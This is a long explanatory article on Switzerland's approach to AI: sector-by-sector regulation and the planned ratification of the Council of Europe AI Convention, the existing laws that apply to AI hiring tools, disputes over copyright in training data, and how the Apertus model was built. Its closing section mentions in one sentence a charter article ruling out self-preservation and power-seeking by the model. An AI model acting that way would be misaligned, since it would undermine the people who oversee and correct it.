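# Artificial intelligence in Switzerland: regulation by sector, the Apertus model and Geneva diplomacy

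## Why does Switzerland have no AI act, and what is it doing instead?

Switzerland has no general law on artificial intelligence (AI), unlike the European Union, whose 2024 AI Act sets rules for AI systems according to their risk. In February 2025 the Swiss government chose a narrower approach. It wants to ratify the AI Convention, the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to adapt Swiss law mostly sector by sector. In the meantime, existing laws, such as those on data protection and financial supervision, apply to AI. The country's federal universities have also built a language model, Apertus, and Geneva will host an international AI summit in June 2027.

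### How Switzerland makes law

The Swiss government, the Federal Council, consists of seven ministers who decide collectively, with no prime minister above them. They come from four parties from left to right, so they have to reach a compromise on a proposal before it can go further. The department in charge then drafts a bill and opens a formal consultation, in which the 26 cantons, the parties and interest groups normally have at least three months to comment. The Federal Council revises the draft and sends it to parliament with an explanatory dispatch. Parliament has two chambers with equal powers, the National Council (200 members, with seats by population) and the Council of States (46 members, who represent the cantons), and both must pass the same text. Citizens can then force a popular vote if 50,000 of them sign within 100 days of the law's publication. This optional referendum also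 covers treaties that require new legislation.

The threat of a referendum has much of its effect before any vote, because drafters trim their bills to avoid opposition from any group that could gather the signatures. This makes lawmaking slow and favours amending an old act over writing a new one. The last full revision of the data protection act went to parliament in 2017 and took effect in September 2023. Members of parliament can also press for action outside this process. A motion obliges the Federal Council to act if both chambers adopt it, while a postulate is only a request for a report.

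The Federal Council also prefers technology-neutral rules, which apply whether a clerk or a program makes a decision, and this counts against a law specific to AI. The Federal Office of Communications (OFCOM in English, BAKOM in German) restated that preference in its *Auslegeordnung zur Regulierung von künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025), the overview of regulatory options on which current policy is based. On this view, Switzerland should keep its proven legal framework and change it where gaps or obstacles appear.

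### From guidelines to a decision

In 2018 the Federal Council set up an Interdepartmental Working Group on AI. The group's 2019 report concluded that Switzerland was well placed and that the general legal framework was in principle sufficient, though particular fields of application needed clarification, in some places considerable clarification. In 2020 the Federal Council adopted seven guidelines for the federal administration. Four ask federal offices to put people at the centre, keep AI transparent and explainable, settle who is responsible, and ensure safety. The other three concern good conditions for developing AI, active Swiss participation in its governance, and the involvement of everyone affected.

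These guidelines had little force. They applied only to the federal administration, and when a Green member of parliament asked about private companies, the Federal Council replied that it could not judge whether firms followed such principles. OFCOM surveyed the federal offices in 2022 and again in spring 2024. Officials knew the guidelines and found them easy to understand, but just over a third of the 2024 respondents wanted changes, mainly more concrete wording. OFCOM conceded that such general guidelines do little to shape an actual project.

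In 2016 the Swiss government thought it hardly possible to foresee the opportunities and risks of AI, and as late as 2022 the Federal Council saw no need for a new general legal framework. Both statements appear in *KI in der Gesellschaft und der Verwaltung*, a set of slides by the Social Democratic parliamentarian Marti, which also shows that members of parliament repeatedly raised the issue. In December 2021 Marti requested a report on the regulation of automated decision systems, and the Green Marionna Schlatter wanted a public register of the algorithms used in the federal administration. In March 2023 Marcel Dobler, a member of the business-friendly Liberals, asked where Swiss law on AI had gaps. By then ChatGPT had appeared, and the EU and the Council of Europe were writing rules.

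On 22 November 2023 the Federal Council commissioned the overview from OFCOM and the foreign ministry's Europe division. About 25 federal offices took part, and the staff compared 20 countries. Unlike Switzerland, most of these had at least a national AI strategy or action plan. The report assessed each option against three goals: strengthening Switzerland as a place for innovation, protecting fundamental rights (including economic freedom), and raising public trust in AI.

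Carrying on as before would have left each federal office to adapt the law in its own field, with no coordination across government. This was the cheapest option and gave companies the most room. But BAKOM's accompanying sector analysis found that very different sectors face similar problems with opaque decisions, data protection and discrimination. The overview says that if each office tackled these problems alone, contradictions and gaps would be likely, and fundamental rights would probably not be protected in time.

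Ratifying the AI Convention would add a coordinated response to those shared problems. OFCOM outlined a minimal and a more ambitious way to ratify it, which differ mainly in how much they would require of private companies.

| | Minimal implementation | More ambitious implementation |
|---|---|---|
| Public register of AI systems | Possible duty for state bodies | Possible duty for private actors too |
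| Discrimination | Further measures, but no wider constitutional guarantees | Possible new rights and duties, including between private parties |
| Risk and impact assessment | State bodies and a limited circle of companies, in less detail | More companies, more detail, perhaps confirmation by an authority |
| Supervisors | Power to investigate, without power to decide or punish | Possible power to decide and to impose sanctions |
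| Coordination | An existing office or a network of offices | Possibly a new office |

The most far-reaching option combined ratification with a product law modelled on the EU AI Act, with risk classes and detailed duties for suppliers and users of AI systems. Its appeal was trade, but adopting rules identical to the EU's would not by itself open the EU market. The two sides would also have to extend their agreement on the mutual recognition of product tests, which OFCOM thought possible in 2028 at the earliest, so Switzerland would have taken on the burden before it got the benefit. OFCOM also expected new trade barriers against imports from countries without such rules. The only cost estimate it could offer was the EU's from 2021, which put compliance at up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI systems and conformity tests at another 2–5%.

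On 12 February 2025 the Federal Council chose to ratify the convention without adopting the product law. Its press release, *AI regulation* (2025), added that work in individual sectors such as healthcare and transport would continue. According to BAKOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), legal changes should be as sector-specific as possible, and only areas central to fundamental rights, such as data protection, will get general rules. This leans towards the minimal version, but the wording allows either.

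### What the AI Convention requires

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, including Switzerland, and is separate from the EU. Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador at OFCOM, chaired the committee that drafted the treaty Swiss law now has to meet. Fifty-seven states, including all the G7 countries, negotiated the text, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May 2024. OFCOM gave consistency with Switzerland's negotiating position as one reason for ratifying the treaty.

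The treaty obliges states to protect human rights, democratic processes and the rule of law from an AI system's design to its decommissioning. It sets out these principles: human dignity and individual autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality and non-discrimination, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Article 14 requires effective remedies for people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects, which means giving them enough information to contest a decision and a way to complain to an authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards and requires that people be told, where the context calls for it, that they are dealing with a machine.

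Article 16, which has the most practical weight, requires states to have a framework for identifying, assessing, preventing and reducing the risks of AI systems. The effort should match the severity and likelihood of the harm, and it must continue while a system is in use. The treaty also obliges states to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but it bans none itself.

The treaty has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and states may choose whether to apply it to national security, although existing human rights law still applies there. Research and development is also exempt, as long as the system is not yet available for use and testing it does not threaten rights.

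The treaty gives states the most latitude over companies. Its provisions apply directly to public authorities and to private firms acting on their behalf. For all other private activity, Article 3 only requires each state to address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. A state may apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records that Ukraine chose other measures and that the EU made a declaration on private actors when it ratified. Switzerland must make the same choice by the time it ratifies. But OFCOM concluded that self-regulation by companies, without any state measures, would probably fall short of the treaty.

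BAKOM published the overview together with the legal analysis behind it, which assumes that Swiss law applies to AI in full and examines how far that law already complies with the treaty. According to the analysis, Swiss law needs no additions on democratic processes, the rule of law and public consultation (Articles 5 and 19). Swiss rules on transparency and oversight, safe innovation, remedies and procedural safeguards (Articles 8 and 13 to 15) exist but do not go far enough. Swiss law largely lacks effective supervision of compliance with the treaty (Article 26) and a general framework for risk and impact assessment (Article 16), although it has fragments of such a framework, such as the impact assessment in the data protection act.

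According to Burkhalter's *Rechtliche Aspekte von KI*, Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, signed the treaty in Strasbourg on 27 March 2025. The signature does not bind Switzerland. Ratification still requires a consultation, a dispatch and a vote in both chambers, and is subject to an optional referendum.

The treaty has also been slow to take effect. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories must ratify it, including at least three Council of Europe members, and it then enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), which counts towards the five but not the three because the EU is not a member state. When Albania signed a month later, the Council of Europe counted 21 signatories. At the end of June 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no date of entry into force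 beside the EU's ratification, so the treaty was not yet in force.

### A bill for 2027 and a toolkit for now

Work since February 2025 has run along two tracks, and the Federal Council took note of progress on both on 28 October 2026. The justice ministry is writing the bill with OFCOM and the foreign ministry. According to OFCOM, it will cover data protection, transparency, protection against discrimination, risk assessment and supervision. The Federal Council plans to open the consultation in spring 2027, as Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026) also reported. The original deadline, the end of 2026, still appears online, for instance in the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI*. Given the steps that follow a consultation, new binding rules are unlikely to take effect before the end of the decade.

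The content beyond those five headings is still open, but the overview gives a few hints, such as widening the existing duty to inform people about fully automated decisions to cover partly automated ones. The law firm Homburger expected more in *Swiss AI Regulation*, its bulletin on the 2025 decision, including mandatory labels on AI-generated content and rules for political advertising on social media, but the government has not confirmed either. Another law firm, Wenger Vieli, notes in *Schweizer KI-Regulierung nimmt Form an* (2025) that Switzerland plans no general classification of AI systems by risk, and asks what will happen to uses that the EU prohibits, such as emotion recognition at work or in schools. The chosen approach would allow Swiss bans, but nobody in government has yet proposed a list.

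OFCOM coordinates the voluntary measures, which consist of talks with individual industries, guidelines, industry standards and commitments by companies. The argument for these measures is that they can start sooner than laws. According to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), participants at an advisory board meeting in February 2026 broadly agreed that laws usually take several years and that faster measures make sense. At the same meeting, representatives of the media and energy industries presented their views on self-regulation. The Swiss media publishers' association already had AI recommendations for its members.

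Two results appeared in October 2026. One is a report on what federal offices are doing or planning in fields such as transport, energy, health and the media. The other is OFCOM's *Guide on an AI Code of Conduct*, a toolkit for associations and businesses that want to write their own rules for using AI. It offers text modules at three levels of detail and suggests a process for drawing up a commitment. The choice of detail may help, since vague wording was the main complaint about the 2020 guidelines. But no company has to adopt a code, and codes alone will not satisfy the AI Convention, according to OFCOM's own legal interpretation.

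### Critics, business and public opinion

Digital-rights groups consider this approach too weak and too slow. In 2024 AlgorithmWatch CH, a Zurich organisation that studies the social effects of algorithms, published an appeal in which a broad coalition urged the Federal Council to act against discrimination by AI. The organisation's director, Angela Müller, blamed intensive lobbying for the delay in Swiss regulation in *«KI ist keine unaufhaltsame Naturgewalt»*, a June 2026 interview with the news site watson. She wants AI companies to meet conditions before their products reach the market, and further conditions for those who deploy AI. She links these demands to the power of the large technology firms, which own the platforms, search engines and cloud services that authorities, schools and newsrooms can hardly avoid. Digitale Gesellschaft, another Swiss digital-rights association, has argued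 since 2022 for a dedicated law on automated decision systems that would cover both companies and public authorities.

Business takes nearly the opposite view. Economiesuisse, the umbrella federation of Swiss companies, welcomed the 2025 decision on the day it came out. Its *Gute Nachricht aus dem Bundesrat* (2025) praises the reliance on existing law with specific adjustments. A year later, its *KI in der Schweiz* (2026) rejected any AI-specific legislation, especially on the EU model, and warned that hasty or excessive rules could stifle the technology's opportunities. The government places itself in between. At the February 2026 meeting, Rösti called transparency and traceability key to public confidence and asked for room to innovate without compromising fundamental rights.

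The critics' best evidence comes from the government's own analysis, in which OFCOM acknowledged that Swiss law covers discrimination by private parties only piecemeal. The constitution, by contrast, forbids the state to discriminate. A job applicant unfairly rejected by a company's software may therefore have less protection than someone treated the same way by a public office. A minimal implementation of the treaty might leave that gap largely open. Müller's charge about lobbying is harder to assess. The Federal Council's decision closely resembles what economiesuisse asked for, but a government that has long preferred technology-neutral law could have reached the same decision on its own.

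The evidence on costs is also weak. OFCOM had no reliable figures on the size of the Swiss AI market, and very few companies answered its questionnaire about the EU AI Act. It found no single position among businesses. Many companies feared bureaucracy and wanted to see first how EU members apply the act, and some asked above all that Switzerland avoid a "Swiss finish", meaning national rules that differ from the EU's or go beyond them.

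Survey evidence does not clearly favour either camp. OFCOM drew on the *DigitalBarometer 2024*, a survey by the foundation Risiko-Dialog, which found that people in Switzerland have mixed feelings about AI and rather little trust in the state to regulate it appropriately. The critics can read this as a demand for firmer rules, but it could equally mean that people doubt the state's competence, in which case a new act would not reassure them much. OFCOM argued that a secure legal framework can build trust because people could then defend their rights.

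Parliament will have the final say unless there is a referendum, and some members have begun to prepare. In October 2026 nearly 30 of parliament's 246 members founded a group on AI, according to Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026). Its president, National Council member Dominik Blunschy of the Centre party, argues that parliament must understand how the technology works before it decides on rules. The founders timed the launch around the consultation and the Geneva summit. The software company Salesforce and the user association swissAI back the group. They have no vote but supply expertise and suggest topics, according to ICTjournal's *Un nouveau groupe parlementaire veut renforcer la place suisse de l'IA* (2026). This gives a large AI vendor regular access to the people who will vote on the bill. The group planned to hold its first event during the winter session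 of 2026 and about two a year after that, and to visit companies and institutions.

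## Which rules already apply to AI in Switzerland?

Until the planned bill takes effect, people affected by AI in Switzerland rely on existing laws, most of which don't mention AI, and their protection depends on who uses the system. For example, a private company in Bern might receive 400 applications for a job, use software to score and rank them, and have a recruiter read the top 30. A federal office might later buy the same software.

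### What the company owes its applicants

The law with the widest reach is the Federal Act on Data Protection (FADP). The Federal Data Protection and Information Commissioner (FDPIC), who supervises compliance with the act, holds that it already applies directly to AI. PPC Land's *Switzerland releases AI regulation report with three governance approaches* dates this position to 9 November 2023. In the commissioner's view, makers and users of AI must disclose a system's purpose, how it works and where its data come from. People should be able to tell whether they are talking to a machine and whether the provider uses what they type to improve the system. The commissioner also considers blanket real-time facial recognition and the general scoring of people's conduct unlawful. These are a supervisor's interpretations of a technology-neutral act, and a court could disagree on the details.

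The company doesn't need a permit and usually doesn't need the applicants' consent. It has to handle their data in good faith, keep to the purpose it stated, collect no more than it needs and make sure the data are accurate. The Code of Obligations is stricter with employers, who may process only data that bear on a person's suitability for the job or that the employment contract requires. Under that rule, scoring qualifications is much easier to defend than guessing at someone's character from holiday photos.

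Under Article 21 of the FADP, a company must tell a person when software alone makes a decision that has legal consequences for them or affects them considerably. If the person asks, the company must also let them state their view and have a human review the decision. These duties do not apply if the person expressly agreed to an automated decision, or if the decision concerns a contract and gave them what they wanted. EU data protection law is stricter because it prohibits such decisions in principle, with exceptions.

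It is unclear whether Article 21 covers the ranking. A human chose whom to hire from the 30 applications that reached the recruiter, but nobody looked at the other 370, so for those applicants the score was in effect the decision. The Act does not specify how much human review exempts a decision from Article 21, so a company whose recruiter clicks through all 400 names might argue that it owes no notice. The bill could narrow this gap if it extends the duty to give notice to partly automated decisions. The same uncertainty affects the right of access, because applicants can ask for the logic behind a decision only if it counts as automated. Even then, the company may withhold details to protect a vendor's trade secrets.

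The company must also carry out an impact assessment beforehand if the processing is likely to create a high risk to people's personality or fundamental rights. The Act lists new technologies as a source of such risk, so software that sorts hundreds of applicants probably counts as high-risk. The assessment describes the processing, rates the risks and sets out countermeasures. If a high risk remains, the company must consult the FDPIC or its own data protection adviser. It does not have to publish the assessment or the consultation.

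Enforcement is weak. The FDPIC can order a company to change or stop its processing, but cannot impose fines. Cantonal prosecutors can seek criminal fines of up to CHF 250,000, normally against the responsible individual, and only for deliberate breaches of certain duties. One such breach is failing to tell people about an automated decision, but prosecution requires a complaint, and people who don't know a decision was automated are unlikely to file one. There is no fine for skipping a required impact assessment.

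### If the ranking discriminates

Suppose the software was trained on the company's past hires and marks down women. The Gender Equality Act bans both direct and indirect sex discrimination in hiring, so even a neutral-looking criterion such as an unbroken career can be unlawful. A rejected applicant can demand written reasons, but she has three months to go to court and can win at most three months' salary. The Act eases the burden of proof in disputes over pay or promotion but not over hiring, so she would have to prove the score's discriminatory effect without having seen the data.

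Applicants have even less legal protection if hiring software marks them down for having a foreign surname or being older. Switzerland has no general anti-discrimination act for private employment, so they have to rely on the Civil Code's protection of personality and the duty to act in good faith, both very generally worded. The criminal ban on racial discrimination covers public incitement and the refusal of services offered to the public, but not ordinary hiring decisions. The disability act's employment rules cover the federal government as an employer, but not private companies.

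This gap existed before AI, and prejudiced recruiters benefit from it just as much. Software can spread bias more widely, because one product can bring the same bias to every company that buys it. It also leaves records, and an investigator can test it by running the same CV under two different names, which isn't possible with a recruiter's past decision. But neither the FADP nor the Gender Equality Act expressly obliges a private employer to run that test.

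### When the EU AI Act reaches Swiss firms

The EU AI Act requires some companies to check for bias, and it can apply to Swiss firms without any Swiss decision to adopt it. It covers providers that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers providers and users outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU. Even economiesuisse, which opposes a Swiss version of the act, acknowledges that the EU law affects Swiss companies active in the EU.

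A Swiss vendor that sells software for ranking job applicants to a firm in Munich has to comply with the EU AI Act. A Bern company that uses the software to fill a post in Bern is probably not covered, even if some applicants live in Germany, but it is covered if it ranks candidates for its subsidiary in Lyon. A head office that draws up one shortlist for posts in both Switzerland and the EU would need legal advice.

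The act classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Providers have to manage risks, examine their training data for bias, document the system and design it so that humans can oversee it. Users have to assign competent people to that oversight, keep logs and inform applicants. These duties were originally set to apply from August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The act's original bans, including the one on emotion recognition at work, have applied since February 2025, so the EU already bans tools that read applicants' feelings from video interviews.

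The EU's efforts to simplify its digital rules came up in the Swiss parliament, where a member named Michel asked what Switzerland would do to ease the burden on its own businesses. Swico, the association of the Swiss digital industry, found the Federal Council's answer unsatisfactory.

### Banks and insurers

If the company is a bank or an insurer, it also answers to FINMA, the financial supervisor. FINMA's Guidance 08/2024, issued in December 2024, explains how FINMA applies existing governance and risk management requirements to AI, and creates no new duties. It draws on weaknesses FINMA had noticed at the institutions it supervises. The right-hand column below applies the guidance to a bank that buys the ranking software.

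| Subject | What FINMA expects | For the ranking software |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Clear responsibilities and staff with enough knowledge | A named person answers for the tool, even though a vendor built it |
| Inventory and risk classification | A broad definition of AI, a complete list of applications and consistent criteria for rating them | The tool goes on the list, with a rating that reflects how far hiring depends on it |
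| Data quality | Rules to ensure complete, correct and suitable data | The bank asks whether past hires are a fair sample |
| Testing and monitoring | Checks of accuracy, robustness and bias, repeated during use | The bank compares scores across groups and again after each update |
| Documentation | A record of purpose, data, choice of model, performance and limits | The bank can reconstruct why it trusted the scores |
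| Explainability | Staff who can understand results and question them | The recruiter sees what drove a score |
| Independent review | Examination of important applications by people who did not develop them | A separate team tests the tool before launch |

FINMA's guidance is more concrete than anything the FADP requires of an ordinary employer. But FINMA's task is to protect investors, creditors, policyholders and the financial markets, so it would treat a biased hiring tool as a risk to the bank. A rejected applicant could not sue on the basis of the guidance.

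FINMA also surveyed about 400 institutions on their use of AI between November 2024 and January 2025. Around half used it in their daily work, and another quarter planned to within three years. Those that used AI had an average of five applications running and nine in development, and 91% of them also used generative AI, such as chatbots. These figures are self-reported. The average number of applications in use is probably well above five today, since so many were in development almost two years ago.

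### The federal office

Applicants are better protected when the federal office takes over the software. The constitutional ban on discrimination then applies, and it covers origin, sex, age, language, religion and disability. A company may process personal data unless doing so breaches the law, but a federal body may do so only if the law provides for it. Profiling, the automated evaluation of traits such as performance at work, normally needs a basis in an act of parliament. The office must label automated decisions and report its processing activities to the FDPIC, who publishes a register of them. The criminal fines for failing to inform people apply only to private persons, so the office does not face them. As with the company, a ranking that merely "assists" a civil servant might not count as a decision under Article 21.

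The federal administration has internal rules on AI in addition to the law. Legal 500, a guide for legal practitioners, notes that the seven guidelines of 2020 also bind outside bodies entrusted with government tasks. The Federal Chancellery's AI strategy for the administration stresses explainability, transparency, and the protection and accuracy of data. Factsheets on generative AI and large language models help staff in their daily work. The Chancellery tells employees that they may and should use AI, provided they follow the rules on information security and data protection, but humans remain responsible for whatever the system generates.

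The Competence Network for Artificial Intelligence is meant to coordinate the federal administration's work on AI. It offers federal staff forums for exchanging experience and an overview of AI projects. On 12 December 2025 the government approved a change to the digitalisation ordinance and took note of plans to strengthen the network (Swiss Federal Council, *Bund plant gezielte Massnahmen für den Einsatz von KI in der Bundesverwaltung*, 2025). A separate article in the amended ordinance makes the network responsible for connecting the offices that deal with AI. Since February 2026 the Chancellery has run the central contact point.

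The network has little money. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Umsetzungsplan zur KI-Strategie der Bundesverwaltung*, the plan for carrying out the strategy, contained eight measures. It covers all kinds of AI except the army's mission-critical systems, and the Chancellery will review it by the end of 2027. In September 2026 Swiss IT Magazine reported that only CHF 2 million was available and that the administration had cut the measures to six. In March the magazine had reported on a CHF 57 million federal tender for data and AI services. The two sums pay for different things, but the administration evidently finds it easier to fund AI than its coordination.

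The Swiss Federal Audit Office counted more than 100 AI projects in federal offices in a 2025 audit and saw strong initiative in them. Before the cut, it expected a sound institutional framework for AI by the end of 2026. More automation is coming, and for a report to parliament the government examined over 130 administrative processes and sorted them into ten types, according to Netzwoche's *Wie KI die Bundesverwaltung effizienter machen soll* (2026). It saw potential in all ten, especially for repetitive tasks with clear, stable procedures and good data. One type is the examination of cases and requests, where errors could do more harm than in recruitment. The government argues that an ageing population and growing volumes of data will leave fewer staff with at least as much to do. It also concedes that the legal framework for these tools is unfinished and that applying it uniformly across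 offices will be hard.

OFCOM has surveyed federal offices twice about AI rules in their own fields. The first survey, for the 2025 overview, went to more than sixty offices. PPC Land reports that 41 replied and that 80% of these thought an overarching approach would not be out of place. A majority considered purely sectoral rules insufficient. These offices know the sectoral law best, so their answers are a problem for a policy that favours sector-by-sector change. The answers support the Federal Council's decision to add some general rules, and perhaps a wider set than it plans.

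The second survey went to all federal agencies and led to the report on sectoral measures that OFCOM presented in October 2026. The drafters of the bill can use the report to see where offices are already acting, but they cannot determine from a list of measures whether the rules work.

### The cantons

The FADP covers private parties and federal bodies, but not cantonal bodies. If a cantonal hospital or school bought the ranking software, cantonal data protection law would govern its use, so applicants' rights would depend partly on where they applied.

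Geneva has gone furthest in its constitution. On 18 June 2023, about 94% of voters there approved a right to digital integrity. The new article includes protection against abusive processing of data about a person's digital life, security in the digital space, a right to a life offline and a right to be forgotten. It also commits the canton to promoting digital inclusion and helping develop Switzerland's digital sovereignty. The text does not mention AI. It binds cantonal and communal authorities, but federal law mostly governs relations between private parties, so an applicant rejected by a private firm in Geneva gains little from it. Voters in Neuchâtel adopted a similar right in November 2024, also with more than 90% in favour.

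The canton of Zurich opened its Innovation Sandbox for AI in 2022. It did not suspend any law, unlike regulatory sandboxes in many countries, which relax rules for selected companies. Companies and public bodies brought projects, and officials and researchers helped them work out what existing law allowed and, in some cases, gave them access to data. The first round tested autonomous machines, smart parking, machine translation for public authorities, AI in schools and automated inspection of infrastructure. The canton published guidance from these projects so that others would not have to repeat the same legal analysis.

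Other cantons are still working out what they need. In January 2025, two members of Zug's parliament asked for a report on the legal basis for AI in the administration, the courts and the police. The Canton of Zug's *Bericht und Antrag des Regierungsrats* (2026) answered that request in June 2026, along with a second one about using AI models in the public sector.

### Who may train on whose work?

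Ranking software increasingly runs on large language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text, including newspapers and books. Swiss law does not make clear whether developers need permission to use these works. The Copyright Act gives authors control over copying, but since 2020 it has allowed copies for scientific research if the process technically requires them and the researcher has lawful access to the works. Lawyers disagree on how much commercial training that exception covers.

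In December 2024 Petra Gössi, a Liberal member of the Council of States, submitted a motion (number 24.4596) whose original text would have required rights holders' consent for any use of their protected works in generative AI, including training. It would also have stopped AI providers from relying on exceptions such as the one for research. The Federal Council supported the motion and the Council of States approved it, which surprised many observers, according to Homburger's *Copyright in the Age of AI*.

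The motion rests on an argument about fair competition. A newspaper pays journalists to produce an article, but an AI company copies it for free and answers readers' questions itself, so they no longer visit the newspaper's site. A consent rule would let publishers charge for their articles before they are copied. An opt-out would put the burden on authors, many of whom would not know how to use it, and could not remove a text from a model already trained on it. Large publishers abroad have signed licensing deals with AI companies, so paying for content is possible in some cases.

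Opponents called the text a de facto ban on AI. Homburger explains that training needs so much material that no developer could get consent from every rights holder, so the rule would make it effectively impossible to train a model in Switzerland. Universities would lose the research exception, and the rule could reach companies that merely use AI in their daily business. The firm expected developers to move abroad and some AI services to disappear from the Swiss market. Its strongest argument is the number of rights holders, since developers could negotiate with a few hundred publishers but not with the millions of people who have written something on the web. The prediction that services would withdraw is more speculative, and the bulletin gives no figures for it. There are also options between universal consent and free use. The developers of Apertus, for example, left out websites that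 had objected to AI crawlers.

The National Council amended the motion in autumn 2025. Its version still aims to protect intellectual property from AI providers, but replaces the strict consent rule with a more open mandate that also takes account of research and of Switzerland as a place to develop AI. This removed the de facto ban and left the difficult decisions about consent, payment and exceptions to whoever drafts the law.

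The Federal Council said it would examine training data and copyright separately from the planned AI bill, although Homburger wanted the bill to cover copyright. datenrecht.ch's *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)* reproduces the statement, which was a reply to a parliamentary question. The Swiss Federal Chancellery lists the Institute of Intellectual Property as responsible for the separate examination. Copyright is also not among the five subjects OFCOM has named for the bill, so the consultation in spring 2027 may well not resolve the dispute.

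A second proposal, the media copyright bill (25.064), would make large online services pay when they display extracts of journalism, as search engines do below their links. Publishers and journalists would be entitled to payment but could not block the use. The Federal Council sent the bill to parliament in 2025. The National Council sent it back, and the Council of States did the same in June 2026, as Swissinfo's *Swiss parliament considers adding AI apps to media copyright bill* (2026) reported. The government must now study how AI affects search engines, platforms and the payment for journalistic content, according to Netzwoche's *Parlament will KI-Anbieter in die Pflicht nehmen* (2025).

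The reason for the detour is that a chatbot that summarises an article in its own words may not display any extract, so a law about extracts could be out of date when it takes effect. Publishers will have to wait longer for any payment, but AI companies may then have to pay as well. Developers would probably prefer a fee to a consent rule, since they could keep training while the two sides argued about the price. The current bill covers only journalism, so novelists, illustrators and musicians would get nothing from it.

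## How was Apertus built, how well does it work, and who else develops AI in Switzerland?

Switzerland's two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, have trained a large language model called Apertus (Latin for "open") under restrictions they chose themselves, while parliament is still debating whose work AI developers may use. The developers publish the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the code, the methods, and the training data or the means to rebuild it. Apertus is therefore fully open, while Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are only open-weight, because their makers release the weights but not the data.

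### The Swiss AI Initiative and Alps

ETH Zurich and EPFL started the Swiss AI Initiative, the research programme behind Apertus, in December 2023. More than 800 researchers at over ten institutions take part. In October 2024 the two universities founded the Swiss National AI Institute to support this work over the longer term. The ETH Board, which oversees both universities, granted the institute CHF 20 million for 2025 to 2028. The telecoms company Swisscom is a strategic partner, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's website, *Open weights, open data, open science*.

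Computing time matters at least as much to the initiative as its grant money. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano opened its Alps supercomputer in September 2024, with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips of the kind used to train large models. The initiative's first allocation was over 10 million chip-hours, equivalent to using the whole machine for nearly six weeks. At a commercial price of two dollars per chip-hour, that would cost about as much as the four-year grant.

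### What went into Apertus 1.0

The first version came out in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights). *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) reports that both were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The raw data covered 1,811 languages, and around 40% of it was not in English. The later training for conversation covered 149 languages and the evaluation 94, so nobody knows how well the model handles most of the others.

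The developers started from public collections of web pages gathered between 2013 and 2024. Websites can use a file called robots.txt to ask AI crawlers to stay away, but most developers who respect these files only follow the version that applied when the page was copied, so a newspaper that objected in 2024 would still have its 2019 articles in the training data. The Apertus team took the two million web domains that supplied the most text, half of them English, and fetched their robots.txt files as of January 2025. If a site now blocked AI crawlers, they deleted its pages from all earlier years. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. Sites whose file they couldn't retrieve stayed in, as did copies of articles on other people's sites.

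To remove personal data, the developers used a program that searched for email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers and replaced them with neutral markers. It did not search for names or medical details, and the team did not run it on mathematical texts or code, where such searches produce many false alarms. In nine languages, the developers also removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic.

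### The Goldfish objective

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it. Training measures the error, called the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. If the same passage comes up often enough, the model can end up reciting it, which is a problem for copyright and privacy. The Goldfish objective, a method from earlier research, leaves some tokens out of the loss:

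Loss = −(1/|G|) × Σ Gᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here P is the probability the model gives to the correct token xᵢ, given the tokens before it. Gᵢ is 0 for tokens the developers leave out and 1 for all others, and |G| is the number of tokens where Gᵢ is 1. The Apertus team left out one token in 50. The model still uses those tokens as context for later ones, but it is not trained to predict them.

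A 500-token passage, about a page of English, therefore has around ten gaps. To reproduce the page exactly, the model has to predict all ten tokens from general patterns in the language. If it has an 80% chance of getting each one right, it will succeed about one time in nine, and at 50% about once in a thousand attempts. A wrong token also changes the context for later predictions, so the text tends to drift away from the original.

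The gaps must fall in the same places each time a passage appears. With random gaps, a model trained on a page 128 times would still have been trained on each token about 125 times and would have learned the page anyway. The team therefore used a hash, a fixed calculation on the 50 preceding tokens, to determine whether each token counts, so identical passages get identical gaps.

To test the method, the developers planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, each between 1 and 128 times. They then gave the model the beginning of a passage and compared the next 500 tokens it produced with the original. Their main measure, Rouge-L, is the share of the original that reappears in the same order, even with gaps. The 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.178 on passages outside the training data and 0.188 on passages repeated 128 times. Even after 128 repetitions, the longest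 unbroken match averaged only six or seven tokens. The model often repeated itself in this test, which could have hidden some memorisation, but a second test with more varied output gave nearly the same scores.

The method's known weakness is near-duplicate text. An extra line break changes the hash and moves the gaps, so the model can learn from one copy the tokens that are hidden in another. The model reproduced 22 of 10,672 test passages largely word for word, all from much-copied works such as Shakespeare's plays, the Bible and the US Constitution. A news agency report that hundreds of sites reprint with small edits could be vulnerable in the same way, but the test with old books doesn't show whether it is. The method also doesn't stop chatbots from summarising articles in their own words, which is much of what publishers complain about.

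### The Swiss AI Charter

After this main phase of training, the developers taught the model to follow instructions and then to prefer better answers. They used an existing program to score the general quality of answers to most questions, but applied their own Swiss AI Charter to about 73,000 prompts on contested moral and political subjects. The charter's eleven articles draw on values such as neutrality, consensus-building and federalism. One article requires that humans keep control and that the AI show no self-preservation or power-seeking.

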